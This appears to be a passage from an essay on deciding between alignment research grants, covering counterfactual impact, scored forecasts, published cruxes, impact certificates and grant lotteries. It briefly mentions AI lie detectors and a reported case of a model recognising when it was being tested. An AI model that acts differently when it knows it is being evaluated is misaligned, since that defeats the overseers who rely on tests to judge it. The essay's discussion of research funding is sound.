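The three colleagues had been estimating two things at once, so the funder now asks them to separate them:

chance the grant makes a difference = chance a company makes the change × chance it wouldn't have made it anyway

They now think each project has a 30 percent chance of leading to a change. With two rival detectors under way, they think there is a 60 percent chance that a company would have made the interpretability project's change without the grant. They put that chance at 20 percent for the testing project. The interpretability project therefore scores 30 percent × 40 percent, or 12 percent, and the testing project scores 30 percent × 80 percent, or 24 percent, which reverses their order. The interpretability project would rank higher again only if the funder thought the rivals had less than a 20 percent chance of making her grant unnecessary.

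This step corrects for the gap between the credit research gets and the difference it makes, but it also makes it easy for people to fool themselves. In *What just happened?*, Ngo compares arguments about marginal impact to the claim that an investor can ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. Both depend on guessing what other people will do while those people are making the same guess. Ngo suggests that people should choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group, such as every funder who might turn the interpretability team away.

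The funder can guard against this by naming who else would do the work. For example, she could write that two groups have early versions and one expects to finish by September. She can ask about that now and score it later, whereas "someone would have done it" is too vague to check.

### Predictions and a year's results

Prieto reproduces the form that Open Philanthropy's staff filled in for each grant. It has columns for the probability, the prediction, the date and the eventual score, along with advice to look through the write-up for "expectations or worries" to turn into predictions. The three stories contain many of both. The funder and her colleagues write three predictions for each project, all due by 31 December 2027 unless they give another date.

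Before anything has happened, she also writes down why the ranking changed, and someone else could check each reason. Interpretability fell from 25 to 12 percent because two rivals have early versions. The tests rose from 20 to 24 percent because nobody she asked knew of a similar set, and because the team now has a plan for models that recognise the tasks.

She funds the tests. Another funder happens to pay for the detector, so a year later she can score all six predictions.

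| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector catches 80% of staged lies in a model it wasn't built on | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| A leading company reports using the detector | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| Another group releases an equally good detector | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| The testing team releases 150 tasks by 30 September | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| A leading company publishes its results on the tasks | 35% | Yes | 0.42 |
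| Another group releases a similar set of tasks | 20% | No | 0.04 |

Her choice looks good because a company is using the tests and somebody else did build the detector. But her Brier score is about 0.256, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Six predictions are too few to show whether she has any skill, and she won't know until the end of 2029 whether any company changed a decision. She can learn from her largest error, which came from the testing team releasing its tasks in November, two months late.

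GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts that the charity evaluator made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. Events it rated as likely happened a little less often than it expected, and unlikely events a little more often. GiveWell also found that it and the organisations it funds were often too optimistic about timing. In January 2022, for example, it predicted what its own cost-effectiveness estimate for a water-treatment programme would be by April 2023, but by then it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. A funder should therefore set a forecast's due date for when the information will be available, and name the person who will check the result.

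Usually nobody else will pay for the project she turns down, so half of her predictions can never be checked. She should therefore include some predictions that don't depend on her grant, such as whether another group releases a detector. These also test her guess about what would have happened anyway, which is the weakest part of the procedure.

### Publishing the assumptions

Ngo wants people like the funder to make part of this public. When they face a complicated decision, they should state their cruxes, the beliefs that would change the decision if they turned out to be false. Others should then expect them to admit when those beliefs have been disproved, or to say openly that the decision now rests on something else. Ngo prefers individuals to do this in their own names, because nobody is answerable for a group's statement.

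As an example, Ngo offers his own view that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity. Readers may disagree, but they can watch whether he sticks to this view or explains why he changed it. He also thinks that if Dario Amodei had publicly said he intended Anthropic not to advance AI capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded better when the company began to do so.

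The funder's crux might be that she chose the tests because she thinks companies will delay a release when the results are bad. Suppose a company gets bad results in 2028 and releases its model on schedule. It would be fine for her to say that she was wrong, or that she now values the tests because they inform governments. But if she hadn't published her crux, she could switch reasons without noticing.

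The proposal is supported by an argument but has not been tested. It could backfire if people defend a belief harder once they have published it, or if they publish only safe beliefs. Scoring predictions helps with the second problem, because a safe prediction earns little credit when it comes true. A crux that can't be settled by a set date is still worth publishing, because readers can at least see when it changes.

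### Paying for results afterwards

Another approach is retroactive funding, which pays for useful research once people can see what it did. A prize is the simplest version. Because researchers need money before they have results, some funders have added impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for a project. An investor buys certificates before the team does the work, and a funder later buys them from the investor for whatever the results seem to be worth.

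In 2023, the blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction site Manifold tried this with 18 projects related to forecasting. The blog's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that investors spent $33,220. Five judges valued each project about six months later, and the organisers paid the median. The medians totalled $21,125, and only one project made its investors a profit. The organisers then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

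The investors faced the funder's problem on a small scale, because they had to guess what later judges would admire. They often guessed wrong, although they knew who the judges were and the judging was only six months away. They put the most money, $8,000, into subsidising betting markets, which the judges didn't particularly want. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site that its founder had valued at $20,000. The founder built it anyway, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000, which would have made it the second most valuable project.

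The judges also had trouble valuing an unfinished project to set up a similar market for journalism in India. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median was $1,000. The organisers had hoped certificates would free them from "having to play prophet", but valuing this project still required a prediction. They offered to let its backers wait and sell later. Alignment research would often raise this difficulty, since much of it is meant for AI systems that don't exist yet.

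Later trials were no more encouraging. Manifund, the organisation that grew out of the experiment, ran three more programmes in 2023 and 2024, but it had trouble attracting investors and found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. In one programme the best projects had received no money in advance, so a simple prize would have worked as well. *What happened to impact markets?*, Manifund's retrospective, says that small trials weren't worth the complication, though its author still thinks the idea could work at a large scale. A commenter objected that most of the money would go to work that people would have done anyway. The founder of The Base Rate Times, for example, went ahead without investors.

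A larger budget doesn't remove the need for good judges. Optimism, a blockchain network that pays for useful software after it has been built, has run much bigger programmes. Its report *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concludes that its very large rounds turned into popularity contests, that yearly feedback was too slow, and that it had struggled to measure whether the funding worked. Optimism later asked voters to choose between formulas for measuring impact instead of between projects, but *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that voters found this too abstract.

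The value judges assign can also depend heavily on how they divide the credit. *When you donate can matter more than where*, another Manifund essay, estimates what 2023 donations to the alignment group Timaeus would be worth now. Timaeus raised $599,700 that year and later joined a merger that formed Resolution. The essay credits Timaeus with 20 percent of $160 million in 2026 funding, or $32 million, which is 53 times what donors gave. The multiple would be 13 with a 5 percent share and 133 with a 50 percent share. All three figures measure how much later funders gave, which may be very different from how much safer AI has become.

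Paying afterwards makes most sense for results that someone can check soon, so the funder could offer a prize for a detector that catches lies it wasn't trained on. A prize for the research that judges credit in 2040 wouldn't be sensible, because somebody would have to finance fourteen years of work based on a guess about which research the judges would choose.

### Spreading money and drawing lots

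She could also accept that she can't rank the best proposals and split the money between them. If half a grant achieved half as much, splitting would yield 12 + 6, or 18 points, using the revised scores, against 24 for funding the tests alone. But the first half of a grant often achieves more than the second. If half the money achieved 70 percent as much, splitting would yield 16.8 + 8.4, or 25.2 points. With these scores, splitting is better whenever half the money achieves more than two thirds as much. That could easily be true of a set of tasks, since 75 good ones may be nearly as useful as 150. It is less likely for a detector that either works or doesn't.

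Splitting would also let her see how both projects turned out, giving her a better record to learn from. The projects might help each other too, as happened when Anthropic's interpretability researchers found that a model had been recognising when it was being tested.

The other way is to draw lots. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013, and several large funders have followed. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes two methods. Most funders set a minimum standard and draw at random from every proposal that meets it. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead estimates a range for each proposal's quality. It sets a provisional funding line, accepts proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below, and draws lots among the rest.

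Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who trusts her probabilities gains nothing on average by drawing lots. A lottery's expected value is an average of the values of the possible choices, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. Tossing a coin between the funder's two projects would yield 18 points on average, 6 fewer than choosing the tests.

The argument for drawing lots therefore depends on not trusting the probabilities. Suppose the funder believes only that the tests are worth between 10 and 40 points and the detector between 5 and 25. The ranges overlap, so either project could be better. If she always picks the tests, she is certain to be wrong when the detector is better, whereas a coin toss gives her an even chance of picking the better project, whichever it is. Goldberg and colleagues use this idea to design a lottery that does as well as possible in the worst case.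 Their proof can't settle whether a funder should care more about the worst case than the average, which is a matter of values.

Research on grant review gives some reason to distrust rankings near the funding line. A study Wang cites found that 59 percent of the 620 grants an Australian funder awarded would sometimes have missed out with a different draw of reviewers. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) sees signs of the NeurIPS pattern across many experiments on peer review: reviewers are better at filtering out weak work than at ranking strong work. That favours a lottery among good proposals over a lottery among all of them. But average scores beat a lottery for the conference papers Wang studied, so even noisy rankings can contain some information.

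Trials of lotteries have found modest benefits. UKRI (2025), Britain's main public research funder, found some evidence that a partly random scheme for environmental research was less biased than earlier schemes, but the difference was small and depended a lot on which proposals happened to win. Panels saved the time they would have spent ranking applications near the funding cutoff. The British Academy also hoped to reduce its assessors' work, according to *Partial randomisation trial extended small research grants*. The UK Metascience Unit considers the evidence too weak to call partial lotteries highly effective. Saving time may be reason enough for a funder with 200 applications to use one, but a funder who has only two projects and a specific reason to prefer one of them would be ignoring that reason if she drew lots.

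### A cheap experiment

Researchers could test the central claim, that imagining the outcome improves people's rankings, in a few months. The easiest way is to use research ideas that others have already tried, which avoids waiting for results. One source is the 35 unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* describes a much larger collection of paired ideas from public leaderboards, with a recorded winner for each pair. Unpublished ideas are better because reviewers can't remember how they turned out, but there are few of them.

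The experiment could go like this:

1. Reviewers read 20 pairs of ideas and say which idea in each pair they expect to do better.
2. The researchers assign the reviewers at random to three groups.
3. The first group writes a future history of the field and asks which idea it would credit. The second explains success, failure and no effect for both ideas. The third rereads the pairs and thinks about them in its usual way for the same amount of time.
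4. Everyone chooses again.
5. The researchers compare how much each group's choices improved.

The third group is essential because half an hour of any extra thought might improve the choices. The first round of choices shows whether one group had better reviewers from the start.

The number of reviewers depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose ordinary rethinking gets 55 percent of pairs right and the three stories get 65 percent. Each group then needs about 370 choices, or 19 people judging 20 pairs each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Three groups would need 57 reviewers, who would cost about $57,000 at half an hour per pair and $100 an hour. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly four times as many reviewers. These are minimum figures because reviewers who see the same pair tend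 to make the same mistake. The researchers should therefore use as many different pairs as they can.

Leaderboard scores are a narrow kind of success, so the researchers could also ask the same reviewers to rank a few dozen current alignment proposals and make dated predictions about each. A year or two later, judges who didn't know which group had made which ranking could check whether anyone had used the work and whether another team had produced something as good. This second stage would cost little more, but the researchers would have to start it before they knew how the proposals turned out.
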